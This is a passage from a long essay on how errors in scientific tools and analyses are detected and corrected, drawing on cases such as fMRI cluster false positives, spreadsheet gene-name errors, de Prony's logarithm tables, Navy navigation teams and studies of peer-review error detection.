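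Noticing the next error took much less expertise. In 2014 the chemists Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published scripts that help calculate the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals a proposed molecule should give. A chemist can compare these with measured signals to identify an unknown compound. In 2019 a team led by Philip Williams at the University of Hawai'i was using the scripts on a compound from cyanobacteria. Chemistry World reports that the compound had eight possible forms that are hard to tell apart by NMR.

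According to a news article distributed by EFCOG (2019), a group of US energy contractors, team member Yuheng Luo got values that didn't match the team's earlier calculations. When students ran the code on their own computers, they found that the answer depended on the operating system. Different systems sort files differently, and the script had relied on the order. ChemistryViews also reports that the results were wrong on Ubuntu 16 and on one of the two macOS versions the team tested.

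Luo needed only an earlier set of numbers to notice the error, and didn't have to suspect the script or understand it. A group that ran every calculation once, on one machine, could have used the script for years without noticing anything wrong. The team then changed the scripts to sort the files correctly and warn users of possible problems. This protects anyone who uses the new version, but does less for the more than 150 papers that the fault may have affected. Authors seldom state their operating system, so a reader usually can't tell which of those papers are wrong, and the authors have to recheck their own.

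Experts caught a more recent error far sooner. In November 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a laboratory in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemist Robert Palgrave publicly questioned the results within days. In 2024 he, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Its software had analysed the X-ray patterns badly, and about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. The Berkeley team accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but defended its claims about what the laboratory could do. The critics could find the errors without knowing how the software worked, but they had to be able to read an X-ray pattern, and the paper had to include the patterns.

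### Cases where specialists knew and users carried on

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, often while a person does a task in a scanner. The software divides the brain into many thousands of small blocks, called voxels, and tests each one for activity. Some voxels will pass by chance, so researchers usually look for clusters. They keep the voxels that pass a first threshold, often p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, and check whether any cluster of them is larger than chance would produce. If the method works, only 5 per cent of studies with no real effect should report any cluster.

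In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested the three most common fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They analysed scans of resting people as if those people had been doing a task, so there was no real effect to find. The share of analyses that reported activity should have been about 5 per cent, but for clusters it was as high as 60 per cent.

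*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that the packages relied on two wrong assumptions about noise: that the correlation between neighbouring voxels dies away quickly with distance, and that scans are equally smooth all over the brain. In real scans the correlation reaches further, so chance produces bigger clumps than the formula allows for. The stricter first threshold of 0.001 greatly reduced the problem. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times to measure how large chance clumps get, worked better still, though not for every design.

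A user could not have discovered this error by looking at a result, because a false cluster looks just like a real one. The error showed up only when somebody ran the software many times on data in which it should have found nothing. The view that every scientist must be able to work without a tool would help little here if it means that users should inspect their own output.

The tests also exposed an ordinary bug in an AFNI program, which for 15 years had underestimated how easily large clusters arise by chance. Its developers fixed the bug in 2015. Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015), a blog post about the preprint, describes a growing number of papers that did most of their analysis in another package and switched to AFNI for this one step. It says they switched because the faulty program gave "better results". The post gives no count, but if it is right,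 some users had noticed that AFNI behaved differently and used it for that reason.

The post says that the field took more than twenty years to discover how badly flawed some of its most common methods were. Some specialists had known for part of that time. One research group had run 1,484 resting scans through SPM and found false positives in up to 70 per cent of the analyses, but Discover's *Cluster Failure* points out that these results got little attention. That changed in 2016, when the group published in a prominent journal and wrote that its findings called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question.

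That number was itself an error, and it spread much faster than the finding. In NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols explains that 40,000 was roughly the number of all fMRI papers, and makes a better estimate. He reckoned that 80 per cent of them reported original data, that 59 per cent of those corrected for multiple tests, that 79 per cent of those used clusters, and that 24 per cent of those used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser:

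40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

About 13,000 more had made no correction for multiple tests, which is arguably worse. The journal at first declined to print an erratum, saying it corrected an interpretation and not a fact, but later agreed. The 2018 paper lowered the estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

AFNI's developers, Cox, Chen and colleagues, also objected. They argued in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) that the inflation was typically much smaller than in the worst cases, and called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". They had a stake in the matter, but readers can learn little about the typical study from a maximum of 60 per cent. Other critics said the pretend tasks were unrealistic. In response, Eklund and colleagues tried two new designs and found essentially the same inflation.

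It is less clear that users changed their methods. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, examined 388 studies published in 2017, of which 270 relied on clusters. About 53 per cent of those 270 used a first threshold looser than 0.001 or didn't report one, down from about 61 per cent in an earlier survey. Yeung ran the search in July 2017, only a year after the famous paper, so many of these researchers had probably finished their analyses before they could have read it. But timing does not easily explain why the recommended threshold appeared in 71 per cent of SPM studies and only 23 per cent of FSL studies. FSL's default was 0.01.

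Defaults seem to have mattered in a neighbouring field too. Researchers who pool many brain-imaging studies often use a program called GingerALE. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* describes a 2016 version that fixed errors inflating false positives and made a stricter method the default. That method became the most popular one in the same year, though its rise can't be credited to the default alone, because a prominent paper was recommending it at the time. Still, unlike good advice, a good default also protects users who don't read the methods literature and have never heard of the problem.

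Even users who hear about the problem may be unable to recheck much old work. Eklund and colleagues expect that for most affected studies, nobody will ever know whether the result would survive a better analysis, because so few laboratories archived and shared their data. They suggest being especially suspicious of clusters that only just reached significance. A cluster much larger than the threshold may well be real.

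Errors in gene names are a purer example of users failing to act, because anyone can spot them. Spreadsheet programs turn some gene names into dates, so SEPT1 becomes 1 September. Bioinformaticians first described this in *BMC Bioinformatics* in 2004. Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* reported a computer search of papers in 18 journals. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704, or about one in five, had such errors.

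The 2016 count got a lot of attention, and Mark Ziemann and his co-authors expected the errors to become rarer. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) reports a wider search that found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 31 per cent. The increase from the earlier figure means little because the new search covered more journals and also recognised dates that had turned into five-digit numbers. The yearly rates within the new search are a better guide, and they were 30.1 per cent in 2014, 29.8 per cent in 2016 and 31.4 per cent in 2020. Papers in *BMC Bioinformatics* itself did only somewhat better, with errors in 19 of 77. *Gene Updater* later examined a small sample of gene name files published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 of 81.

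An author can check for gene names that have been turned into dates in under a minute by sorting the column, which brings any dates to the top. Abeysooriya and colleagues blame software makers, reviewers, editors and authors, especially senior authors. They also mention an argument that the errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. If that is true, authors may have had little reason to look. Abeysooriya and colleagues respond that the dates are a symptom of a larger problem, because a spreadsheet can silently alter data among thousands of rows, and most such changes will be harder to spot than a date.

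These findings favour the individual view. Specialists knew about the fault, explained it, counted it twice and published a simple check, and about three papers in ten still had the error. But the remedies that don't depend on each author's care came from a few people. The committee that names human genes began renaming the vulnerable ones, so that SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1, and in October 2023 Microsoft gave Excel a setting that turns the conversion off. Neither remedy is complete. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable names across 104 groups of organisms, and other languages add more, since a Finnish spreadsheet can convert TAMM41 to a January date. Old files also stay in circulation. SSPsyGene's *How the Gene-Symbol Parser Works*, which documents a genetics database, lists dates among the things the database's import software still has to handle.

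A small reserve of scientists who can work without a tool therefore protects others best when it can change the tool. The chemists could repair a script, and GingerALE's developers could change a default. But Eklund's group could only recommend a threshold, and the bioinformaticians who wrote the 2004 warning had no control over Excel. On the community view, somebody in the field must know about a fault and either have some power over the tool or have everyone else's attention.

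### Errors that have to be found one paper at a time

Errors in how each user applies a tool can't be fixed centrally. Data leakage is the main example in machine learning. Researchers normally test a model on data it hasn't seen, and leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training. The model then looks more accurate than it is. For instance, a researcher might fill in missing values using averages from the whole data set before splitting it into training and test data.

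Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected published reports of leakage from many fields. Their 2023 paper listed 17 fields and 294 affected papers, and by 2024 their list had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. They also reexamined studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Several had reported that complex models clearly beat the older statistical ones, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

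The growing count of affected papers shows that people keep finding leakage, but it doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common. The count includes only papers that somebody has gone back to examine, usually someone who could read the code and knew the subject. Leakage recurs across science like a systematic error, but each instance occurs in one paper's analysis, so benchmarking the software won't reveal it. Users also rarely suspect it, because the only sign is a better result than expected.

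Invented references are similar, except that checking them takes no special skill. In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported more than 100 of them in about 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for its 2025 meeting. The authors hadn't looked these references up, and the reviewers had missed them. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it had an interest in finding them, but anybody can check its report by looking up the references.

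Someone who knows the subject may spot a made-up reference without looking it up. In 2025 Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, was reading a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for the Australian government. It cited a book by one of his colleagues that he had never heard of and that seemed outside her field. The book didn't exist. Rudge found further mistakes, and Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, and it refunded part of its fee. He was an outsider, which fits the community view, but he caught the error because he happened to read that report and know that colleague, and a community can't count on this for every document.

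| Case | Who noticed, and how | How long it took | Papers affected | Whether the correction spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chang's protein structures | Outsiders, from conflicting evidence; another laboratory then proved it | 5 years | 5 withdrawn | Yes, by retraction |
| NMR scripts | A user, from two sets of numbers that disagreed | 5 years | Possibly more than 150 | To new users; old papers need rechecking |
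| A-Lab | Chemists, from the published X-ray patterns | Days | 1 | Disputed |
| Clusters in fMRI | Statisticians, by testing the software on resting brains | More than 20 years | Roughly 2,500 to 3,600 at the loosest thresholds | Slowly, and hardly at all among FSL users |
| Gene names | Bioinformaticians, later by automated search | Known since 2004 | 3,436 found in the 2021 count | No fall by 2020 |
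| Data leakage | Researchers who reexamined individual papers | Varies | 648 listed by 2024 | One paper at a time |

### Why users don't notice

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that people who rely on a trusted source tend to mistake its understanding for their own. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97 per cent accuracy may come to feel they understand it, and so stop asking the questions that would expose a mistake. Messeri and Crockett don't think better AI would fix this, since people would trust a more impressive tool more.

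In experiments, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it more highly, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions with help from AI.

This is decent evidence that the illusion exists, but these weren't scientists judging their own research. A biologist may be more realistic about a statistics program than a student is about a chatbot, and may also have more professional pride at stake. For scientists, Messeri and Crockett mainly cite overoptimistic claims about machine learning, including the leakage findings. Those show that researchers made mistakes and believed the results, but don't establish the specific claim that they felt they understood more than they did.

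The older cases only partly support the explanation. Scientists who left "1-Sep" in a list of genes had no illusion about what it meant, and most likely never looked at it. Chang's case fits better because he trusted his program completely. But Messeri and Crockett suggest that the risk may be low when scientists use AI for work within their own expertise, such as code they could have written themselves. Chang's program was ordinary software, written in his own laboratory for a task in his own field, and he still didn't question it, so familiarity can evidently make people less careful too.

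Messeri and Crockett also warn of scientific monocultures, in which so many researchers use the same methods that errors become harder to see. The cases fit this claim much better. Higgins had biochemical evidence that didn't depend on crystallography, Luo had numbers from another run, and Eklund's group had scans for which the right answer was known. Each could compare the tool's output with something that didn't share its fault. How well they understood the tool mattered less, at least for noticing the error.

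Machine learning can make such comparisons harder. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) discusses shortcuts, where a system predicts accurately by using features that have little to do with the subject. For example, a network might sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by picking up non-medical information in them. Its accuracy looks excellent, and people often can't put the feature it uses into words, so a user may see nothing odd. Ratti holds that scientists control a tool only if its behaviour answers to their discipline's standards and "one or more scientists" can trace how it works. The words "one or more" express the community view, but the tracing requirement applies more to explaining a fault than to noticing one. The usual way to catch a shortcut is to test the system on images from another hospital, which a doctor can arrange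 without being able to trace how the system works.

When one system plans an experiment, runs it and interprets the result, nobody may have independent numbers to check that result against. King lists the automation of error among the dangers of such systems. A-Lab's own software assessed whether the lab had succeeded, and the independent reading came from outside chemists who decided on their own to look at the patterns.

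## How work is divided so that few people need the whole skill

A group can decide in advance who does each part of the work and who checks it, rather than wait for volunteers like A-Lab's critics. Groups in revolutionary Paris and on a US Navy ship did this and got accurate results, although many of their members could not have done the whole job. The Paris group kept its members at strictly separate levels, while those on the ship learned one another's jobs.

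### Layers: de Prony's tables

In the 1790s France adopted decimal measures for angles as well as lengths and weights, so it needed new trigonometric tables. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of the national land survey, had to produce them, along with the logarithms of all whole numbers up to 200,000. He could not have finished in his lifetime by the old methods. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* (1824), he recalled opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop at the chapter on pin-making and deciding to manufacture logarithms the same way.

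Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed some of the first calculating machines, described such a division of work in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers, handed these out and collected the finished sheets. Sixty to eighty other people filled in the sheets by adding and subtracting, and nine in ten of them knew no other arithmetic.

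The adders could do this because of the method of differences, which Babbage explains with a table of squares:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

The first difference is the gap between one square and the next. The second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next, and it is always 2. Someone who has only the top row can add 1 and 3 to get the next square, add 3 and 2 to get the next first difference, and continue indefinitely without knowing what a square is.

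None of the differences of logarithms and sines stays exactly constant. But over a short stretch a high-order difference barely changes, so an adder can treat it as constant if somebody supplies fresh starting numbers before the error builds up. De Prony's sheets had 100 lines. The calculators filled in the first line and an adder filled in the other 99. Most of the logarithms had five columns of differences, so each took five additions. De Prony says an adder did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, which comes to about two sheets.

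The method also makes checking cheap, because a calculator can work out what the last line should be directly from the first. If a table starts with the value *a*, the first difference *b* and a constant second difference *c*, the value *n* lines further down is

*a* + *nb* + ½*n*(*n* − 1)*c*

For the squares, with *n* = 99, this is 1 + 297 + 9,702 = 10,000, the square of 100. If the adder's last number is also 10,000, the lines in between are very probably right, because each is calculated from the line above. An adder who makes the first difference 1 too large on line 40 will be 60 too high on line 100.

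Babbage writes that the calculators could verify the sheets without repeating the work or even looking at all of it. They probably used a test like the one he proposed for his own machine in an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy. He claimed that if the last number on a page agreed with one calculated beforehand, the whole page must be correct. That is slightly too strong, because two slips can cancel out. As a further safeguard, de Prony had two separate workshops do every calculation. When a minister asked for a shorter, portable edition, de Prony had his workers calculate it afresh in nine days, twice over, because anyone who copied it from the big tables would have made mistakes.

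None of this protects against a wrong first line, because two workshops that start from the same wrong numbers will produce the same wrong sheet. Babbage warned Davy that people who calculate independently from the same printed tables will arrive at the same errors. A friend of Babbage's had corrected more than 500 errors in one set of French astronomical tables.

Babbage also reports that the adders who knew the least arithmetic usually made the fewest mistakes. De Prony had said much the same in 1824, and Babbage may have taken the claim from him. Neither gives any figures, and de Prony's numbers are not always dependable. He later put his workforce at 150 to 200, while surviving pay lists suggest that he never had more than about 25 adders at once. Still, the claim is plausible, because people who understand a calculation may get bored with repeated additions or be tempted to take shortcuts.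 But the claim covers only mistakes in addition, and an adder who received a wrong first line would have produced wrong results even by adding correctly.

This arrangement makes the lowest layer of work easy to hand to a machine. Babbage estimated that his machine would cut the number of people needed from 96 to 12 by replacing all the adders and some of the mathematicians. He expected skilled people to keep supervising the machines, as the calculators had supervised the adders. The change would have removed almost no checking ability, because the adders had never had any.

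### What a user of the tables has to know

Babbage was mainly interested in saving money on skilled labour. In *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology*, Shieber uses the same case to ask what people need to learn something from a group like this. He rejects what he calls the personalist requirement, that a hearer gains knowledge from a speaker only if the hearer can, perhaps unconsciously, tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones. Most philosophers who write about testimony accept this requirement.

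Suppose one of de Prony's adders tells you the logarithm of 15,000. The adder doesn't know what a logarithm is, but the number is reliable because the starting values were right and somebody checked the sheet. So judging the adder would tell you little about the number. Shieber calls this the non-locality of expertise, meaning that expertise belongs to the arrangement and not to the person you ask.

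Shieber thinks hardly anyone can judge the arrangement itself. The people inside it see only their own part. Those who worked out the procedures may have left long ago without passing on their reasons, and being good at a task doesn't make someone good at analysing an organisation. Yet people plainly do learn things from such groups, and would otherwise know very little. Shieber concludes that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and a reliable process produced the belief. That process may include other people and instruments, and the person doesn't have to be able to assess it.

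Shieber asks even less of users than Hardwig, who wanted them to have good reasons for trusting the expert. If Shieber is right, the 1,980 researchers in the invented field may not need any reasons for trusting the twenty, as long as the whole arrangement is in fact reliable.

De Prony's tables don't fully support Shieber's suggestion that perhaps nobody in a reliable system needs to know how it works. Shieber admits that an outsider could know a system's track record without knowing how it works, but says that few people ever look at one. In de Prony's case several people did. The astronomer Delambre had the tables for months and tested them thoroughly before he vouched for their accuracy, and the makers of other tables compared theirs with de Prony's. The mathematicians also knew exactly why the additions produced logarithms. So the case shows only that most of the people in a reliable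 system can be ignorant of how it works.

Shieber also makes an exception for places where trust is unwise. A tourist in a souk needs a positive reason to believe a shopkeeper who says that the first price is the best available. But then somebody has to work out whether a new analysis tool is more like the tables or the shopkeeper, and a user who can't judge sources is unable to do that.

### Overlap: a ship's navigation team

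Part of Shieber's evidence comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigators on US Navy ships, the subject of *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995). He found that a novice with social skills but little ability to calculate can do useful work in a well-arranged team. Like de Prony's adders, these novices do simple work that they may not fully understand, but they become more skilled over time.

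One person can usually navigate a ship on the open sea, but near a harbour the job takes a team of up to ten, who typically work out the ship's position every three minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship look at landmarks through a telescopic sight and read each one's bearing, which is its direction measured clockwise from north. They report the bearings to the plotter's station, and the plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark. The ship must be somewhere on each of these position lines.

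Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team always uses three. The lines never meet perfectly, so they form a small triangle, and a mistake in any one of them makes it bigger. If the landmark is two nautical miles away, an error of one degree moves the line by about 70 yards. The third line therefore helps the plotter catch mistakes, roughly as the last line of a sheet did for de Prony's calculators. This check is less dependable when all three bearings are wrong by the same amount, as they would be if the compass were off. If the ship and the landmarks also lie on one circle, the lines will still meet neatly, but in the wrong place.

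A ship may have another safeguard against that. In a forum discussion of Hutchins's paper *The Technology of Team Navigation*, someone who watched this work on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 says a separate team plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup.

Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed and recorded teams on several ships. The sailors made surprisingly many errors, but their teams caught and corrected nearly all of them. Seifert and Hutchins attribute this partly to how sailors' careers progress. A sailor starts with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and moves on to jobs that process what the bearing takers report. Careers therefore follow the same path as the data, though as far as Seifert and Hutchins could tell, nobody had planned this. As a result, anyone who receives a bad number has usually done the job that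 produced it and has a good idea of what went wrong.

An example from Seifert and Hutchins shows why this experience helps. At noon, with the ship already west of the harbour, a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice marked a spot four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance, and a more experienced sailor pointed out that they couldn't keep going west until they got there. If the ship is *h* hours from harbour, it can go on for (4 − *h*)/2 hours before it has to turn round. From one hour out, that is an hour and a half, but the novice's spot was three hours away, and the trip back from there would take another four. Seifert and Hutchins think the novice had started from a more familiar problem, finding the distance to a known place. A senior who recognises this can train the novice by explaining the mistake as well as correcting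 the answer.

It helps that the sailors work close together. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, which draws on Hutchins's book, notes that senior sailors are near enough to oversee the others, help them and take over from them. AcaWiki's summary of Hutchins's 1990 paper *The technology of team navigation* adds that sailors often help with one another's tasks, so the actual division of labour looks very little like the official one.

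Overlap doesn't catch every mistake. A bearing taker tends to treat a bearing as three digits to read out, and so may report one that makes no sense as a direction. Seifert and Hutchins suggest changing the display to show the whole compass circle, to remind bearing takers what the digits mean. Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for mistakes. That takes a skilled person away from the calculations, which may then contain more errors. Heavy workloads are a bigger problem, since tired or hurried people make more mistakes and have less attention for other people's.

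### When the compass failed

Hutchins was able to see how such a team copes when it loses a tool. As a large ship was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown put its gyrocompass out of action. A gyrocompass points to true north, and the sights used its readings, so the bearing takers had been able to read true bearings directly. Now they could only measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. The team had to work out the rest from the magnetic compass:

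true bearing = angle from the bow + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own iron, and it changes with the ship's heading. Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north at a given place. Suppose a landmark is 75° to the right of the bow, the compass shows a heading of 310°, and the two corrections are 2° and 14°. The four numbers add up to 401°, and subtracting a full circle of 360° gives a true bearing of 41°.

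Three landmarks with three additions each require nine additions for every position, and a few minutes earlier the team did not have to do any of them. The last three terms are the same for every landmark sighted at the same moment, so one person can add them up once and another can add each landmark's angle to the total. This reduces the work to five additions, but a team has to find such an arrangement while the ship is still moving.

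*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the sailors on this team went through a rather chaotic search, trying different ways to order the calculation and share it out, before they settled into a stable pattern. Looking back, Hutchins thought it was the sort of solution one would hope a designer might produce. Some of it came from deliberate thought, but the division of the mental work mostly arose as each sailor adjusted to whatever seemed to be needed at that moment. In a hypothetical case, a sailor who has just looked up one correction might add it to the heading before passing the number on, and the next sailor would come to expect a number that already includes it. Hutchins concludes that the team was using the solution before any of its members could have described it.

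This is the best-known example of what Hutchins calls socially distributed cognition, in which a group of people and their tools do thinking that no member does alone. Hutchins argues that such a group can have cognitive properties of its own. De Prony's workshops also fit, but their mathematicians had planned the division of work beforehand. If their method had failed halfway through, the adders could not have gradually arrived at a better one, because they didn't know what the numbers were for.

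The ship is only one case, and Hutchins had no similar team without overlapping skills to compare it with. Luck and good training may also have played a part. But the case shows that a group can recover from the loss of a tool even if no member already knows a replacement procedure, though its members need to understand enough of the task to improvise.

### Who answers for the result

When the thinking is spread across a group and its instruments, it is less clear who is responsible for a wrong answer. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued in 2004 that people and instruments can produce knowledge together as one system, but that only the people can be responsible for anything. On this view, de Prony is responsible for the tables, although he calculated hardly any of the numbers in them. One responsible person might be enough for a large project.

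Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard argued in 2016 that the person using an instrument has to monitor it, so that they would notice if it began to go wrong and would respond. The plotter who watches the size of the triangle meets this condition, but the bearing taker who reads out three digits without thinking probably doesn't. Applied to science, their view comes close to the position that every user must be able to notice a suspicious result, while only a few need to be able to redo the work.

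Andy Clark argued in 2015 that people don't need to keep watch in this way. Skilled users pay no more attention to a familiar tool than to their own memory, and Clark thinks the brain can learn how far to rely on it without conscious checking. This is plausible for a sailor who plots readings on a chart every few minutes and soon runs into trouble if one is bad, but less so for Geoffrey Chang's group, whose crystallography program gave them very little feedback during the five years they trusted it. Many scientific tools don't provide much of the feedback that unconscious monitoring needs. Koskinen, who cites all three accounts, thinks none of them fits easily with both the use of opaque AI systems and the kind of trust that science requires.

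### One room and a scattered field

The two designs ask different things of their members. In de Prony's, most people need one narrow skill, a few need to understand the whole method, and every finished sheet has to go back to someone who can check it. On the ship, people need to know their own job and the jobs below it, and they need to be near enough to see or hear one another. Judging from these two cases, the designs are also vulnerable to different things:

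| What goes wrong | Layers | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone makes a slip | The check on the finished sheet exposes it | A colleague usually notices it |
| A junior member leaves | Anyone who can add can take over | A senior member can cover the job |
| The experts leave | Work stops when the starting numbers run out | The next most senior people may manage |
| The formula or instrument is faulty | Every sheet is wrong, and the duplicates agree | Somebody may notice that the position is implausible |
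| A tool stops working | The experts have to design a new procedure | The members can rearrange the work themselves |
| There is too much to do | The work takes longer | People make more errors and catch fewer |

A single laboratory can divide its work much as the ship's crew does. Doctoral students collect and clean the data, more experienced researchers analyse them, and the head of the laboratory has usually done both jobs at some point. But this works only while the jobs stay the same. The head of a laboratory that has just adopted a new analysis program may never have done what the students now do. If the program replaces the most junior job, future heads won't have done that job either. The same problem arises on ships when instruments work well for a whole career, and the US Navy has gone back to teaching navigation by the stars.

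A whole field is much less like a ship. A biologist who uses a protein structure has usually never worked as a crystallographer, so a scientist's career doesn't follow the path of the data as a navigator's does. Colleagues in other cities can't overhear a mistake. The navigators also found out within minutes if a position made no sense, and they all wanted the ship to stay off the rocks, whereas a wrong result in science may sit in a journal for years without causing its authors any trouble.

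In some ways a field resembles de Prony's workshops, with a few people writing the software and a great many running it. But de Prony's adders handed their sheets back to be checked, whereas the results of a statistics program go into a paper, and the people who understand the program may never see them. Reviewers see some of the results, but usually without the data or the code, and they seldom have a check as quick as comparing the last line of a sheet with a number calculated in advance. To copy de Prony's design, the invented field would have to send its 10,000 results a year to the twenty specialists, who would need a test that took them minutes rather than days.

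## How many checkers are needed, and how much they can check

Few scientific results can be checked as quickly as one of de Prony's sheets could be from its last line. The specialists in the invented field would usually have to read an analysis and look for errors, and even careful readers miss some. The obvious remedy is to have more than one specialist read it.

Suppose *n* people check the same wrong result, and each has a probability *p* of catching the error, whatever the others do. Each misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

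1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.3, one checker catches 30 per cent of errors, two catch 51 per cent and ten catch 97 per cent. This supports the community view, because ten fairly poor checkers would be enough for almost any result that reached them. But it depends on *p* being as high as 0.3 and on the checkers missing errors independently.

### What reviewers catch

The best evidence on *p* comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors in a manuscript and counted how many the reviewers mentioned. Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the BMJ, a general medical journal, did this in 1998 with a paper that had eight weaknesses. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports commented on an average of two, so *p* was about 0.25. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

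In a larger experiment, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which puts *p* between 0.29 and 0.33. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it helped only slightly. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another experiment in which 68 per cent of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript didn't realise that its results failed to support its conclusions.

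These experiments measure what reviewers write down, which may be less than they notice. In a letter to Times Higher Education, someone who had reviewed one of the BMJ's test papers without knowing it was a test recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. The reviewer listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. That is a good review for an editor's purposes, but it would have scored three out of eight in the experiment.

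A checklist can raise *p* a great deal. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, gave inexperienced reviewers an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard list of what a report of a clinical trial should contain. These reviewers identified 86 per cent of the inadequately reported items, compared with 20 per cent for the usual review process. They also raised more false alarms, correctly passing 61 per cent of the adequately reported items, compared with 77 per cent for the usual process. The tool helps only with items that someone thought to include in the list.

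Reviewers differ a lot in ability. If every reviewer had had the same chance of catching each major error in the first BMJ paper, independently of the other errors, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4 (the square root of 9 × 0.29 × 0.71). *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, reports an actual figure of 1.9. These differences don't affect the formula if an editor picks reviewers at random, because each pick still has the average chance of catching a given error.

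Differences in how easy errors are to catch are more damaging. Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected the BMJ papers noticed that the randomisation was biased, but the average for all major errors was only about 30 per cent, so they must have caught some others much less often. Extra reviewers will mostly catch the same easy errors.

### When everyone misses the same error

Take an extreme case, in which a fifth of all errors are invisible to every checker but each checker still catches 30 per cent overall. Each must then catch 37.5 per cent of the visible errors, because 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. Ten checkers catch

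0.8 × (1 − 0.625¹⁰) ≈ 0.79

so 79 per cent of errors, compared with 97 per cent if they miss errors independently.

| Checkers | Independent | A fifth of errors invisible to all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% |

Testing checkers one at a time would not distinguish these two fields. In the second field, an eleventh checker adds almost nothing, and a thousand more would not get past 80 per cent.

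The figure of a fifth is invented, but software engineers have measured how often people who work separately make the same mistakes. They did so because of N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Airbus already used a two-program variant in the slats and flaps of the A310, and the system disconnected itself if the programs disagreed. This protects against a fault in one program but not against a fault that both share, because the programs will then agree.

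*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of the method. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

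Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times in the million cases. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those occasions eight programs failed together.

The students' shared background doesn't explain their common faults, since the ones Knight and Leveson first analysed all turned up at both universities. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make mistakes in the same places even without any contact. They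 concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless.

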